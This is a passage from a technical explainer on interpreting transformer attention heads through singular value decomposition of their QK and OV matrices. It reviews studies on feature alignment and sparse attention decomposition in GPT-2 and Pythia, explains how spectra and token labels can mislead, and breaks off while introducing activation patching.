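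The 0.143 baseline measures how well random guesses do, not how well the procedure does on random directions. It would be more informative to run the same labelling on random directions in the same layer, or on the singular vectors of a random matrix of the same shape and rank, and compare the scores with those of the real directions. The other studies used baselines closer to this. Elhelo and Geva used randomly initialised heads to set their threshold and random heads in the removal test, and the work on CLIP removed random singular terms.

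### What a reading of the weights establishes

A singular term of an OV matrix acts on an attended token's component along $v_k$ in the same way on every input, including untested prompts, apart from the scaling by layer normalisation. Negative claims can be even stronger. If a feature's direction is perpendicular to all of the head's input directions, no prompt will make the head copy that feature from one position to another.

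Labels are less certain than the directions they describe. A token label assumes that the residual stream deep inside the model still resembles a token embedding, and a label from text depends on the text used. But reading the weights shows what a head can do without anyone having to choose prompts, so it doesn't favour the tasks researchers already had in mind. Elhelo and Geva scored whole models this way and recovered heads that earlier studies had identified, along with previously unreported heads that perform similar operations.

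## When singular vectors match the features a head uses

The first term of the SVD is the rank-1 matrix that best approximates the whole matrix, the second is the best rank-1 approximation to what is left, and so on. This rule doesn't depend on names or grammar, so the algebra alone doesn't make a singular direction meaningful. Yet several groups, including Merullo and colleagues, have found that the features a head uses tend to lie close to its singular vectors.

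In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco and colleagues ask why singular vectors match features. They consider only QK matrices, and they count a feature as aligned if it has a high cosine similarity with one of the matrix's singular vectors. Even one feature aligning this way is surprising. Several aligning is more surprising, because singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, and a model that represents more features than it has dimensions can't make all its features perpendicular.

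### A toy model with visible features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues built a small model whose features they could see. It starts from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input is a list of features, each present with some probability and at a strength between 0 and 1. The autoencoder gives each feature a direction, adds the directions of the features that are present, and must recover the list from the sum. This sum represents a token in the residual stream.

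They then added one attention head, which compares a query token with several key tokens. Its training target is a table whose entry $T_{ij}$ sets how much the attention score should rise when feature $i$ is in the query token and feature $j$ is in the key token. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together to reduce both the reconstruction error and the attention error.

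Without an attention head, the model arranged 20 features in 10 dimensions as ten opposite pairs, one per dimension. Franco and colleagues then trained the model with a head that had to attend when feature 0 was in the query token and feature 1 was in the key token. The head's QK matrix ended up with a single large singular value, whose singular vectors matched feature 0 on the query side and feature 1 on the key side. These two features also became perpendicular to all the others, leaving the remaining 18 to share eight dimensions.

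The larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions. The head had to respond to 20 pairs of features, with target strengths that fell steadily from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the target strengths.

In a run with four pairs, the pair with the highest target aligned first. Around step 1500, the first query direction turned to align with a feature that hardly moved. The second query direction kept shifting until about step 4000, and then the second feature abruptly moved as well. So the weights turn towards the features, which lowers the attention error, and the features move apart, which lowers the reconstruction error.

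An earlier argument in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) helps explain why the weights align this way. Among all rank-1 matrices of a given norm, the one that gives the highest score to a query vector $x$ and a key vector $y$ is proportional to $xy^\top$, whose singular directions are $x$ and $y$. A head that has to score one pair highly therefore needs the smallest weights when their singular directions match that pair.

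The result held across changes in the number of features, the size of the head, the number of key tokens and the balance between the two errors. It failed only when features were so rare that the pairs the head was supposed to detect almost never appeared. But alignment is easier in the toy model than in a language model, because the toy model's feature directions can change to fit the one head that reads them. In GPT-2 small, 144 heads and 12 MLPs share one residual stream, so a change that helps one of them may interfere with another. Franco and colleagues leave open how several heads would divide up the features.

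### The direction a head detects with

A head that points straight at a feature will also respond to any other feature that overlaps with it. Theorem 1 of Franco and colleagues describes what happens in that case. Suppose the attending token can contain features $f_1,\dots,f_N$ and the attended token can contain $g_1,\dots,g_N$, all of unit length. The head should attend when the attending token contains $f_1$ and the attended token contains $g_1$. Define

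$$C_f = \sum_i f_i f_i^\top, \qquad C_g = \sum_i g_i g_i^\top.$$

If the features occur independently and equally often, $C_f$ is proportional to the covariance of the attending tokens, so it records the directions in which they vary most. The theorem states that the training loss has a unique minimum,

$$W_{QK}^{\star} = \alpha\,(C_f^{-1}f_1)(C_g^{-1}g_1)^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This matrix has rank 1, so its query direction is $C_f^{-1}f_1$ and its key direction is $C_g^{-1}g_1$, each scaled to unit length. These are the "covariance-whitened" features.

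Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Let the query side have the features $f_1 = (1,0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6,0.8)$. Then

$$C_f = \begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_f^{-1}f_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.75\end{pmatrix},$$

and scaling to unit length gives the singular vector $u_1 = (0.8,-0.6)$. Its dot product with $f_2$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so the head ignores $f_2$ entirely. Its cosine with $f_1$ is only 0.8. If the singular vector had pointed along $f_1$ itself, the head would have responded to $f_2$ 60% as strongly as to $f_1$.

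A singular vector is therefore the direction the head detects with, which need not be the direction in which the model represents the feature. A cosine of 0.8 might look like a mediocre match, but in this example the detection is perfect. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to write a feature into the stream. Since

$$(0.8,-0.6) = 1.25f_1 - 0.75f_2,$$

adding the singular vector to a token adds some of $f_1$ but also takes away some of $f_2$, and this can affect any other component that reads $f_2$.

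Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax's output. At the minimum, the head's attention pattern must equal the target pattern on every input, so their scores can differ only by a constant. Subtracting one key token's score from the others removes that constant, so the head's matrix and the target matrix must give the same value for every pairing of a query token with a difference between key tokens. The query token vectors and the key difference vectors each span the whole space, so the matrices must be equal.

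This argument shows that the head learns its target, but the whitening comes from how Franco and colleagues define that target. When features outnumber dimensions, no matrix can give a score of 1 to the chosen pair and exactly 0 to all the others. They therefore use a target built from $C_f^{-1}f_1$, the vector whose dot products with the features come closest, in squared error, to 1 for $f_1$ and 0 for the rest. This compromise is sensible, but the theorem doesn't prove that a head trained on the all-or-nothing rule would learn this target. The problem doesn't arise in the two-dimensional example because two features fit exactly in two dimensions. The toy runs used the simpler target table, so they are separate evidence for the alignment.

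Whitening makes no difference to the direction if the features are spread evenly. In that case $C_f$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the singular vectors match the features exactly. For uneven features, Franco and colleagues write

$$C_f = \frac{N}{D}(I + E_f),$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions, and measure the unevenness by the largest absolute eigenvalue of $E_f$. A second theorem guarantees approximate alignment when this number is small. It requires a value below 0.5, and if both sides are equally uneven, the bound rules anything out only below about 0.11. The two-dimensional example has a value of 0.6.

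Real features seem to be far more uneven than that. As a stand-in for GPT-2's features, Franco and colleagues used the directions learned by sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The unevenness of these directions ranged from 10 to 55 across layers. If they resemble the real features, the second theorem gives no guarantee for GPT-2.

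They tested this range in the toy model by freezing the features, stretching them along one random direction, and training only the head. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 even near the top of the range. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they compared each feature with the best match among the ten singular vectors, and a random direction in ten dimensions would score about 0.6 on that measure.

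Multiplying the singular vectors by $C_f$ improved the match considerably, as Theorem 1 predicts. In the two-dimensional example, this turns $(0.8,-0.6)$ into $(0.8,0)$, which points exactly along $f_1$. Doing the same in a language model would require knowing $C_f$. One could estimate it from the covariance of the residual stream, but this assumes that features occur independently and about equally often, which is unlikely for language.

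### Sparse attention decomposition

Researchers can't check alignment directly in a language model without a list of the true features, but they can test one of its consequences. Each of the QK matrix's 64 singular terms contributes $\sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j)$ to the attention score. If each feature the head uses matches one singular vector, and other features are nearly perpendicular to that vector, then a contribution is large only when the two tokens contain the corresponding pair of features. When a head attends because of one or two such pairs, it should therefore have one or two large contributions and many small ones. This pattern is called sparse attention decomposition. It describes the head's behaviour on a particular pair of tokens, and it can occur even if all 64 singular values are similar.

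The attention score itself isn't quite the right quantity to decompose, because a term that adds the same amount to every token's score has no effect on where the head attends. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore work with relative attention, which is the score of one token minus the average score of the others. If $\ell_j$ is the score of token $j$ and there are $m$ tokens to choose from, it is

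$$\tilde{\ell}_j = \ell_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\ell_i.$$

Franco and Crovella's poster on the same work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, lists two useful properties of relative attention. First, it is linear in the scores, so it splits into singular terms in the same way, with $x_j$ in each contribution replaced by $x_j$ minus the average of the other tokens. Second, it is positive whenever the head gives token $j$ more than a uniform share of its attention, $1/m$, because $e^{\ell_j}$ must then exceed the average of the other exponentials, which is at least the exponential of their average score. The converse doesn't hold, since one very low score among the other tokens can make relative attention positive for a token that gets little attention.

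There are two ways to measure how sparse a decomposition is. One is the reconstruction count, the smallest number of contributions whose sum reaches the full relative attention. Suppose there were only five contributions, 6, 3, 1, −1 and −2. They add up to 7, the largest alone falls short, and the largest two give 9, so the count is 2. The other measure is

$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k |c_k|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k c_k^2},$$

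where $c_k$ are the $n$ contributions. It equals 1 when all contributions have the same size and $1/n$ when only one is nonzero. For the five numbers above it is 0.66.

The reconstruction count is easier to interpret than $S$, but it is also more likely to be low by chance, because the remaining contributions can cancel. If 64 contributions were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and their sum was positive, the largest three or so would usually be enough to reach that sum. A low count is more informative when the total is large compared with the typical contribution. $S$ avoids this problem by using absolute values.

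### Results in GPT-2 and Pythia

The first evidence from a language model came from the 2024 study, in which Franco and Crovella ran GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts. They looked at cases where a head gave more than half its attention to one token, and treated as noise the largest set of contributions that summed to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 contributions remained, and often only two or three. The count was also low on 256 passages of ordinary text, so the IOI prompts alone don't explain it.

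The number of terms each head relied on fits what the head does. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, relied mainly on a single term. Inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly used the same set of about six terms. Name-mover head 9.9 used more, including 12 that each appeared at least 100 times. When a head wasn't attending strongly to a token, a different but also small and consistent set of terms dominated its score.

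Duplicate-token head 3.0 was an exception and spread its score over many terms. Franco and Crovella expected this because a head that checks whether two tokens are identical has to compare them along many directions. So a dense decomposition may mean that no small set of features can describe the head's task, rather than that the SVD has failed to find the head's features.

They also checked what the terms for head 9.9 respond to by projecting each token's residual stream onto the subspace spanned by the 12 key directions and measuring the length of the projection. This length cleanly separated names from other words. That is good evidence that the subspace relates to names, but a 12-dimensional subspace could contain a "name" feature without any single singular vector matching it.

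The 2026 study by Franco and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 test with relative attention on 128 IOI prompts. The reconstruction count was small for most heads and varied with their role. Franco and colleagues also tested whether sparsity appears as a model learns, as it did in the toy model. They used Pythia-160M because its developers released copies saved throughout training. They tested 12 heads that earlier work had identified as part of Pythia's IOI circuit, using a single IOI prompt about Simon giving a basketball to Andrew.

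$S$ fell during training, so the contributions became more concentrated. By the end, one to four of the 64 singular directions were typically enough to rebuild a head's relative attention. Some of the 12 heads ended up much less sparse than others, perhaps because they respond to more features. The fall resembled the one in the toy model, but this result comes from only one prompt, so it's hard to know how typical it is.

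The sparsity depends on the directions of the singular vectors. When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the vectors while keeping the singular values, the fall in $S$ disappeared. A simpler explanation is that a few singular values are much larger than the rest, so their terms dominate whatever the tokens contain, but sparsity produced by the singular values alone would have survived the rotation.

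This control rules out the simpler explanation, but rotating the singular vectors produces a different matrix, which no longer attends as the head does. The control therefore compares a trained head with a scrambled one that has the same singular values. A stricter test would keep the matrix and split it into 64 rank-1 terms in other ways, such as by the 64 coordinates of the head's query and key vectors. If the SVD gave sparser contributions than many of these alternatives, that would show that the singular vectors are special, not just the trained matrix.

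Surprisingly, the largest contributions to relative attention in Pythia often came from the terms with the smallest singular values. This is further evidence against the simpler explanation, but it differs from the toy model, where the most important features had the largest singular values.

Theorem 1 suggests a possible reason. The singular value of a feature's term is proportional to the lengths of $C_f^{-1}f_1$ and $C_g^{-1}g_1$. If $f_1$ lies in a direction where tokens vary a lot, the inverse covariance shrinks it, and a small weight is enough to produce a large score. Whatever the reason, examining only a head's strongest terms is risky. Cho and colleagues, for example, labelled the top three query and key directions of each head, and in Pythia such a selection could miss the directions that matter most for the IOI task.

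### Crowded heads and shared directions

So far the toy head had at least as many dimensions as feature pairs to detect. With fewer dimensions, alignment can't be complete, because a head with five dimensions has only five singular terms. When Franco and colleagues trained such a head on between five and ten pairs, the pairs with the highest targets each had their own term, and the pairs with the lowest targets all shared the term with the smallest singular value. The head could no longer distinguish the features in the pairs that shared a term, and could match a feature from one pair with a feature from another. But most singular vectors still matched a single feature, and a larger head behaved the same way.

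Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained single attention heads to find a token that matched the query on two hidden variables, each with several independent coordinates. When the coordinates of both variables fitted within the head's dimensions, the head kept the two variables separate. When they didn't fit, coordinates from the two variables became mixed. The other toy model may have behaved differently because its features had unequal targets, so the head could drop the least important ones, whereas here every coordinate helped to find the right token.

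This work also shows that a feature can take up several dimensions. To find such a feature, Lee and colleagues collected the head's query and key vectors in cases where a chosen variable matched and cases where it didn't. They averaged the outer products $qk^\top$ within each group and took the SVD of the difference between the two averages. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, this recovered the right number of dimensions for each. Swapping two tokens' coordinates in both recovered subspaces moved the head's attention from one token to the other, while swaps in random subspaces had much less effect.

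However, the researcher has to choose the variable beforehand, and the head may divide the information differently. In the toy heads with enough dimensions, for example, the variables split into their individual coordinates. The QK matrix's own singular vectors require no such choice, but if several coordinates matter equally, their singular values will be about equal too, and then only the subspace spanned by the corresponding singular vectors is reliable.

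Rotary position encoding seems to be less of an obstacle. Franco and colleagues tested a version of the toy model with rotary encoding and 16 positions. The singular vectors of the plain query-key product still aligned with the features, including one pair whose target varied with the distance between tokens. The model represented features that should work at any distance in the slowly rotating parts of the query and key vectors.

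The sparsity in GPT-2 and Pythia is expected if singular vectors align with features, but it could have other causes. Franco and colleagues suggest that some singular vectors may align with directions that many features share. A head could then have one large contribution because most tokens have a large component along such a direction, without detecting anything specific. Relative attention removes whatever the attended tokens have in common, but it doesn't correct for the attending token. The rotation control can't distinguish the two explanations, because it would destroy the sparsity in either case.

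A singular vector could also detect a mixture of features that often occur together. In an IOI prompt, the indirect object is a name, a person and a word near the start of the sentence. A single large contribution doesn't show which of these properties the head responds to, and the evidence for Pythia comes from only one prompt. Prompts that vary the properties separately would help distinguish them.

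Franco and colleagues cite other studies in which directions derived from singular vectors were interpretable or affected the model's performance, but they did not examine features directly in real models. In their work on ACC++, they also report that the signals they extract from these directions can often be described briefly in plain language. Interventions can add evidence that the model uses a direction. This doesn't establish that the direction matches a single feature, because a head's behaviour can depend just as much on a singular vector that mixes two features.

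## Ways a spectrum can mislead

A researcher can prepare and decompose a head's matrices correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about what the head does, usually because the decomposition leaves something out, such as how large the head's inputs are or what later layers do with its output. Most of these mistakes are easy to reproduce in a two-by-two matrix.

### Large singular values with small inputs

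If a head attends fully to a token $x$, the amount it writes along the output direction $u_k$ is

$$u_k^\top W_{OV}\,x = \sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x),$$

because the output directions are perpendicular and the other terms drop out. The singular value is only one of the two factors. Suppose a term has singular value 10 and tokens typically have a component of 0.1 along its input direction. It writes 1. Another term, with singular value 2 and a typical input of 3, writes 6. A plot of the singular values would make the first term look five times stronger, when in practice it writes six times less.

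A term's singular value sets an upper limit on how much it can write. Before the learned gains and offsets apply, layer normalisation moves every token onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the stream (Molina, 2023, *Traveling Words*). In GPT-2 small the radius is about 27.7, so a term can write at most about 27.7 times its singular value. Real tokens vary much more in some directions than in others, so ranking terms by singular value alone can give the wrong order. If tokens were spread evenly in all directions, their typical component along any one direction would be 1, and the order would be right.

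The remedy is to weight the spectrum by the inputs. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the vectors the head reads, measured on real text. The covariance of the head's output is then

$$W_{OV}\,\Sigma\,W_{OV}^\top = (W_{OV}\Sigma^{1/2})(W_{OV}\Sigma^{1/2})^\top,$$

so the squared singular values of $W_{OV}\Sigma^{1/2}$ are the variances of the output along its main directions. In the example, if the two inputs are uncorrelated, the weighted singular values are 1 and 6. If the inputs always rise and fall together, the head only ever writes along one direction, a mixture of the two original outputs in the ratio 1 to 6. The weighted spectrum then has a single nonzero value of about 6.1, although the weights still contain two terms.

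For an OV matrix, $\Sigma$ should be the covariance of the attention-weighted averages of the tokens, because the head multiplies those averages by $W_{OV}$. Weighting all tokens equally would include many that the head never attends to. For a QK matrix, the corresponding product is $\Sigma_q^{1/2}W_{QK}\Sigma_k^{1/2}$, with one covariance for the attending tokens and one for the attended tokens. If the two kinds of token were independent and had mean zero, the squared singular values of this product would add up to the variance of the attention score before scaling.

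Weighting makes the result depend on the text. A feature that appears once in 10,000 tokens contributes almost nothing to the covariance, so its direction can fall to the bottom of the list even if the head handles it perfectly. Both spectra are worth keeping, because the raw one shows what the head could do and the weighted one shows what it usually does.

### Small singular values that matter

The same formula shows why it is risky to discard small singular values as noise. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked at both ends of the spectrum in BERT-base, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1 8B. Their test for learning compares each weight matrix with a random one. If an $m$-by-$n$ matrix, with $m \le n$, has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, the Marchenko-Pastur law places nearly all of its singular values between

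$$\tau(\sqrt{n}-\sqrt{m}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau(\sqrt{n}+\sqrt{m}).$$

Singular values outside this range suggest that training changed the matrix. For a 768-by-3072 matrix, the range runs from about $28\tau$ to $83\tau$, so a value can fall below it as well as above it. For a square matrix, the lower limit is zero, so a value can only fall above the range.

Staats and colleagues then tested whether the outliers were related to the data. They computed the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, which are the main directions in which a layer's inputs vary, and found each singular vector's largest dot product with any of them. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, vectors at both ends of the spectrum reached more than 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for a random direction in 768 dimensions. The overlap was considerably lower for vectors whose singular values fell inside the random range. So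 some of the smallest singular values belong to directions in which the inputs vary systematically, and a direction with a small singular value can still produce a large output if the input along it is large.

To measure the effect, they sorted the singular values of every matrix of one type into ten equal groups, set one group to zero throughout Pythia-410M, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text.

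| Matrix type in Pythia-410M | Values outside the random range (block 10) | Effect of removing singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | Large ones | Greatest for the largest tenth, then declining down the spectrum |
| Attention output | None | Small, apart from a few singular values |
| MLP up- and down-projection | Large and small ones | Greatest for the largest tenth, but greater for the smallest tenth than for the middle ones |

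The abstract of the final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* (NeurIPS 2025) summarises the removal experiments as showing that singular values outside the random range matter far more than those inside it.

This supports a fairly modest claim about attention heads. The smallest singular values mattered most in MLP matrices, while the larger values were generally more important in the query, key and value matrices. Each attention matrix the study decomposed also covers all the heads in a layer, so its singular directions can mix several heads. The study decomposed each matrix separately, but a head's behaviour doesn't determine the singular values of its value weights or output weights alone. The stronger evidence about single heads comes from Pythia-160M, where the smallest singular values often made the largest contributions to attention, and from an intervention test in which the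 strongest direction mattered little.

The smallest singular values can matter in a fine-tuned model. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values after fine-tuning, but hardly changed when they removed them before. According to the abstract of the paper's final version, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning stores information in this part of the spectrum. But when the values were removed first, fine-tuning also gave the model a chance to repair the damage, so that result doesn't show that the small values were unimportant before fine-tuning.

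Other researchers have found that removing small singular values can help. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) builds on LASER, a method that raises accuracy on some tasks by removing the weaker terms from carefully chosen matrices, without fine-tuning. This is consistent with the earlier finding, since a matrix can contain terms that hurt one task and help another. *SMoA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with few parameters, cites Staats and colleagues in arguing that one can't assume the weak terms are noise. It measures the loss from a cut-off as the sum of the discarded $\sigma_k^2$. This sum is accurate for the weights, but it describes the loss in output only if the inputs are spread evenly.

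Sometimes the strongest direction does predict behaviour. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, studied tokens whose vectors become extremely long inside the model. They approximated the modules responsible with a matrix and found that the matrix's leading input direction triggers this growth.

### Copying scores that miss most of the head

A head can get a perfect copying score and mostly promote the wrong name. Take "Mary" and "John" again, with a column for the name the head reads and a row for the name whose logit it changes:

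$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 1, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. But when the head attends to "John", it adds 1 to the logit of "John" and 10 to the logit of "Mary". The problem is visible in the singular value decomposition, which has singular values 10.1 and 0.1. The term with the larger value reads almost only "John" and writes almost only "Mary".

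Eigenvalues miss this because the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are just its diagonal entries, whatever stands above them. The 10 could be 1,000 and the score would still be 1. More generally, the singular values equal the absolute eigenvalues only if the matrix is "normal", which means that it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. For any other matrix,

$$\sum_i |\lambda_i|^2 < \sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

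In the example the two sums are 2 and 102. The difference, 100, is the square of the entry that the eigenvalues ignore.

One can therefore report the ratio of the two sums beside the copying score. Here the ratio is about 2%, which suggests that the score describes very little of what the head does. But a low ratio needs to be compared with a baseline. A GPT-2 small head with random value and output weights would have a ratio of only about 4% for its 768-by-768 OV matrix, because a random head reads from one small subspace and writes to another.

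The eigenvalues of such matrices are also sensitive to small changes in the entries. If the 0 in $M$ becomes 0.4, the eigenvalues change from 1 and 1 to 3 and −1, and the copying score falls from 1 to 0.5. The same change moves each singular value by at most 0.4. A copying score that changes this much with a small amount of noise in the weights is a poor basis for any claim about the head.

The copying score is also defined inconsistently, so two papers can report different scores for the same head. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* describes it as the fraction of eigenvalues that are positive, whereas the ratio used so far weights each eigenvalue by its size. For eigenvalues of 10, −1, −1 and −1, the fraction is 0.25 and the weighted score is 0.54.

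The score doesn't depend on where the head attended in any particular text, which makes it useful for scanning a whole model. Elhage and colleagues also tried one alternative measure that would have caught this example. It counts how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, and here only "Mary" does.

### Attention scores that cancel

A term in a QK matrix affects attention only if the attended tokens differ in their component $v_k\cdot x_j$ along the term's key direction. If they all have the same component, the softmax cancels the term, however large its singular value.

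Suppose there are three tokens and a query with a component of 1 along each of two query directions. The first term has singular value 20, and all three tokens have a component of 5 along its key direction, so it adds 100 to every score. The second term has singular value 1, and the tokens have components of 3, 0 and 0 along its key direction, so it adds 3 to the first token's score only. Ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the softmax gives the first token 91% of the attention. Removing the first term would not change the attention, but removing the second would make it uniform.

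The key bias cancels in the same way, as Molina also notes, but the query bias doesn't. A correction for this should therefore remove the average on the key side only.

GPT-2 contains an exact example of a cancelling term. Write $y$ for the output of layer normalisation. Its entries are $\gamma_i$ times numbers that sum to zero, plus $\beta_i$, so

$$\sum_i \frac{y_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i}$$

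for every token. Let $c$ be the vector with entries $1/\gamma_i$. Adding $ac^\top$ to the key weights, for any vector $a$, then moves every key by the same amount and leaves all attention patterns unchanged. But a large $a$ gives the QK matrix a large singular value. Folding layer normalisation into the weights removes this term completely, which is another reason not to skip that step.

Folding doesn't remove directions along which tokens happen to be similar. Finding those requires running the model and comparing the average of $v_k\cdot x_j$ with its spread within each prompt. A large average and a small spread indicate a term that mostly cancels. This can be corrected by subtracting the mean of the attended tokens in each prompt before computing the key covariance $\Sigma_k$. The weighted spectrum is then unaffected by whatever the keys have in common, for the same reason that relative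 attention is. Dropping a term just because it is constant for most tokens is risky, because if the first token in the text is the exception, the term may determine how much attention that token gets.

An attention score of zero can mislead too. Molina notes that because the QK matrix has a rank of at most 64, some queries attend to all keys equally, and some keys lie outside all of a head's key directions and get a score of zero from every query (biases aside). The head can still attend mostly to one of these keys, because zero may be the highest score. If one token scores 0 and two others score −5, the first gets almost 99% of the attention.

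Spectra can still be useful for sorting heads or layers. The post *spectral taxonomy of qk circuits in transformer models* groups attention layers by the shape of their QK spectra, without running the models or choosing a task, and proposes this as a way to speed up the search for circuits. A few terms with no effect may do little harm for that purpose. A claim about what a particular layer attends to would need to be checked on actual tokens.

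### Token lists for directions that aren't about tokens

Every direction, even a random one, has a list of top tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and the ten highest of that many draws from a normal distribution lie roughly 3.5 or more standard deviations above the mean, so top scores that look exceptional may be due to chance. Related tokens also tend to have similar embeddings, so if "dog" ranks high on a random direction, "Dog" and "dogs" probably will too, and the list will seem to have a theme.

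A good control is to rotate the head's output directions at random within the subspace they span, which changes the axes but not the subspace. If the new directions' token lists look as coherent as the original ones, the SVD's axes aren't special, although the subspace may still be meaningful. Comparing with a fully random matrix is easier but wouldn't show whether the axes are meaningful or only the subspace is.

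One argument for token labels is that they can agree within a head. Molina cites earlier work in which most of the output directions in some heads shared a single topic. This is harder to explain by chance, because unrelated random directions should produce unrelated themes. It suggests that the head's subspace has a topic, but not that each singular vector is a separate concept within it.

Labels also fail when a direction carries information for a later layer. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* notes that a head's output can go to other heads, to MLPs or to the unembedding. A token list reflects only the last of these. In a stream with three coordinates, the unembedding might read the first two, which stand for "Mary" and "John", while a later head reads the third. If an earlier head writes $(0.01, 0, 1)$, the top token is "Mary", but almost all of its output is a signal to the later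 head. The inhibition heads in the IOI circuit are a realistic case, because their signal to the name movers need not resemble any word.

The ranking hides the problem because it omits the size of the scores, so one should compare the length of $W_Uu_k$ with its length for random directions. If $W_Uu_k$ is unusually short, the token list describes a side effect. The next step is to multiply $u_k$ by the query, key and value weights of later heads to see which heads could read it.

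Molina's geometric account gives a reason to use token labels in every layer. All layers share the residual stream, and the model compares the final vector with the word vectors, so every point in that space has a meaning in terms of words. The token list does correctly describe a head's direct effect on the logits, because the vector the head writes stays in the stream unless something cancels it. But the direct effect may be a small part of the total, which is probably one reason that labels work better in upper layers, where fewer components remain to read the head's output.

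### Features that aren't perpendicular

The SVD always returns perpendicular directions, whether or not the features a head uses are perpendicular. Suppose a head copies two features with equal strength, "France" along $f_1 = (1,0)$ and "Europe" along $f_2 = (0.6,0.8)$. Its OV matrix is

$$f_1f_1^\top + f_2f_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 1.6 and 0.4. The singular directions are proportional to $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$. Someone labelling them would report a strong direction for "France and Europe" and a weak one for "France as opposed to Europe", and neither is a feature the head copies.

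Adding noise to the weights and repeating the decomposition wouldn't reveal this, because 1.6 and 0.4 are far apart and the directions are stable. A better sign is that the two terms are always active together. A token with only "France" has components of about 0.89 and 0.45 along the two input directions, and one with only "Europe" has 0.89 and −0.45. If the sizes of two terms' inputs keep a fixed ratio across many prompts, the SVD may have split two overlapping features between them.

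The spectrum fails more completely when a head copies more features than its subspace has dimensions. Suppose a head copies three features equally, and the features lie in a plane at angles of 120 degrees. The OV matrix is then 1.5 times the identity matrix. Both singular values are 1.5, any pair of perpendicular directions is a valid choice of singular vectors, and nothing in the matrix shows that there were three features. A head in GPT-2 small can have at most 64 singular terms, and the model may well represent more features than that in the subspace the head reads.

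This is less serious when the features barely overlap. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.04. If a head copies one such feature with strength 2 and another with strength 1, each singular direction lies within about four degrees of one feature. If the strengths are equal, however, even this small overlap makes the singular directions the sum and difference of the two features. In QK matrices, a singular vector can also detect a feature well without pointing along it, by the whitening theorem.

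Weighting by covariance doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, because features that often occur together merge into one strong direction. Another approach is to use a dictionary of directions that needn't be perpendicular, such as one from a sparse autoencoder. If the columns of $D$ are those directions, each entry of $D^\top W_{OV}D$ gives how much of one direction the head's output contains when it reads another. This allows for more than 64 features, but the result depends on the quality of the dictionary, and an effect along one direction will also appear in the entries for directions that overlap with it.

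### What later layers do with the output

Suppose a head writes 3 units along a "Mary" direction at the END position. A later head at the same position might read that direction and write −3 units along it, cancelling the first head's output, or write another 3 units and double the effect. A different head might also have already written the same thing. The first head's weights are identical in all these cases, so no decomposition of them can distinguish the cases.

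Weight analysis can also include later components, by multiplying a head's output directions by the matrices of each one to see which connections are strong. This narrows the search and can rule out some connections completely. But a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small has 72 heads in the layers after it, each of which can read its output through the query, key or value weights. That makes 216 connections, without counting the seven later MLPs, which aren't linear. Some overlap is inevitable, because a random vector has about 29% of its length inside any given 64-dimensional subspace, so almost every later head could read a little of it. Whether a later head passes any of this on depends on where it attends, and so on the prompt.

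Sreeram and colleagues use a quantity that takes the later layers into account. If $L$ is the model's loss on some examples and $G$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to a weight matrix, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_k} = u_k^\top G\,v_k.$$

This gradient measures how the loss would change if one singular value increased slightly and every later component responded as usual. If the gradient is positive, shrinking that singular value should reduce the loss. The method uses these gradients to choose which matrices to reduce, replacing LASER's search through every matrix with a single gradient step on 100 examples. The formula also applies to the OV matrix of a single head.

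Computing the gradient requires running the model, so it is no longer evidence from the weights alone. It also describes only the effects of small changes. Removing the name mover heads in GPT-2 small causes backup heads to partly compensate, but a slight change to one singular value may not trigger this self-repair.

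## Measuring a head's effect by ablation and patching

To find out whether later layers use a head's output, researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric. They then replace the outputs of individual heads while the model runs. For heads with a large effect on the metric, they test which connections carry that effect.

### Prompts and a metric

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard patching procedure as three runs of the model. The first run uses a clean prompt and stores the output of every head. The second uses a corrupted prompt, which calls for a different answer. In the running example, this could be the same sentence with Mary as the giver. The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one head's output with its stored value from the clean run.

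The metric is the logit difference, taken as "Mary" minus "John" in all three runs. Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The normalised effect is

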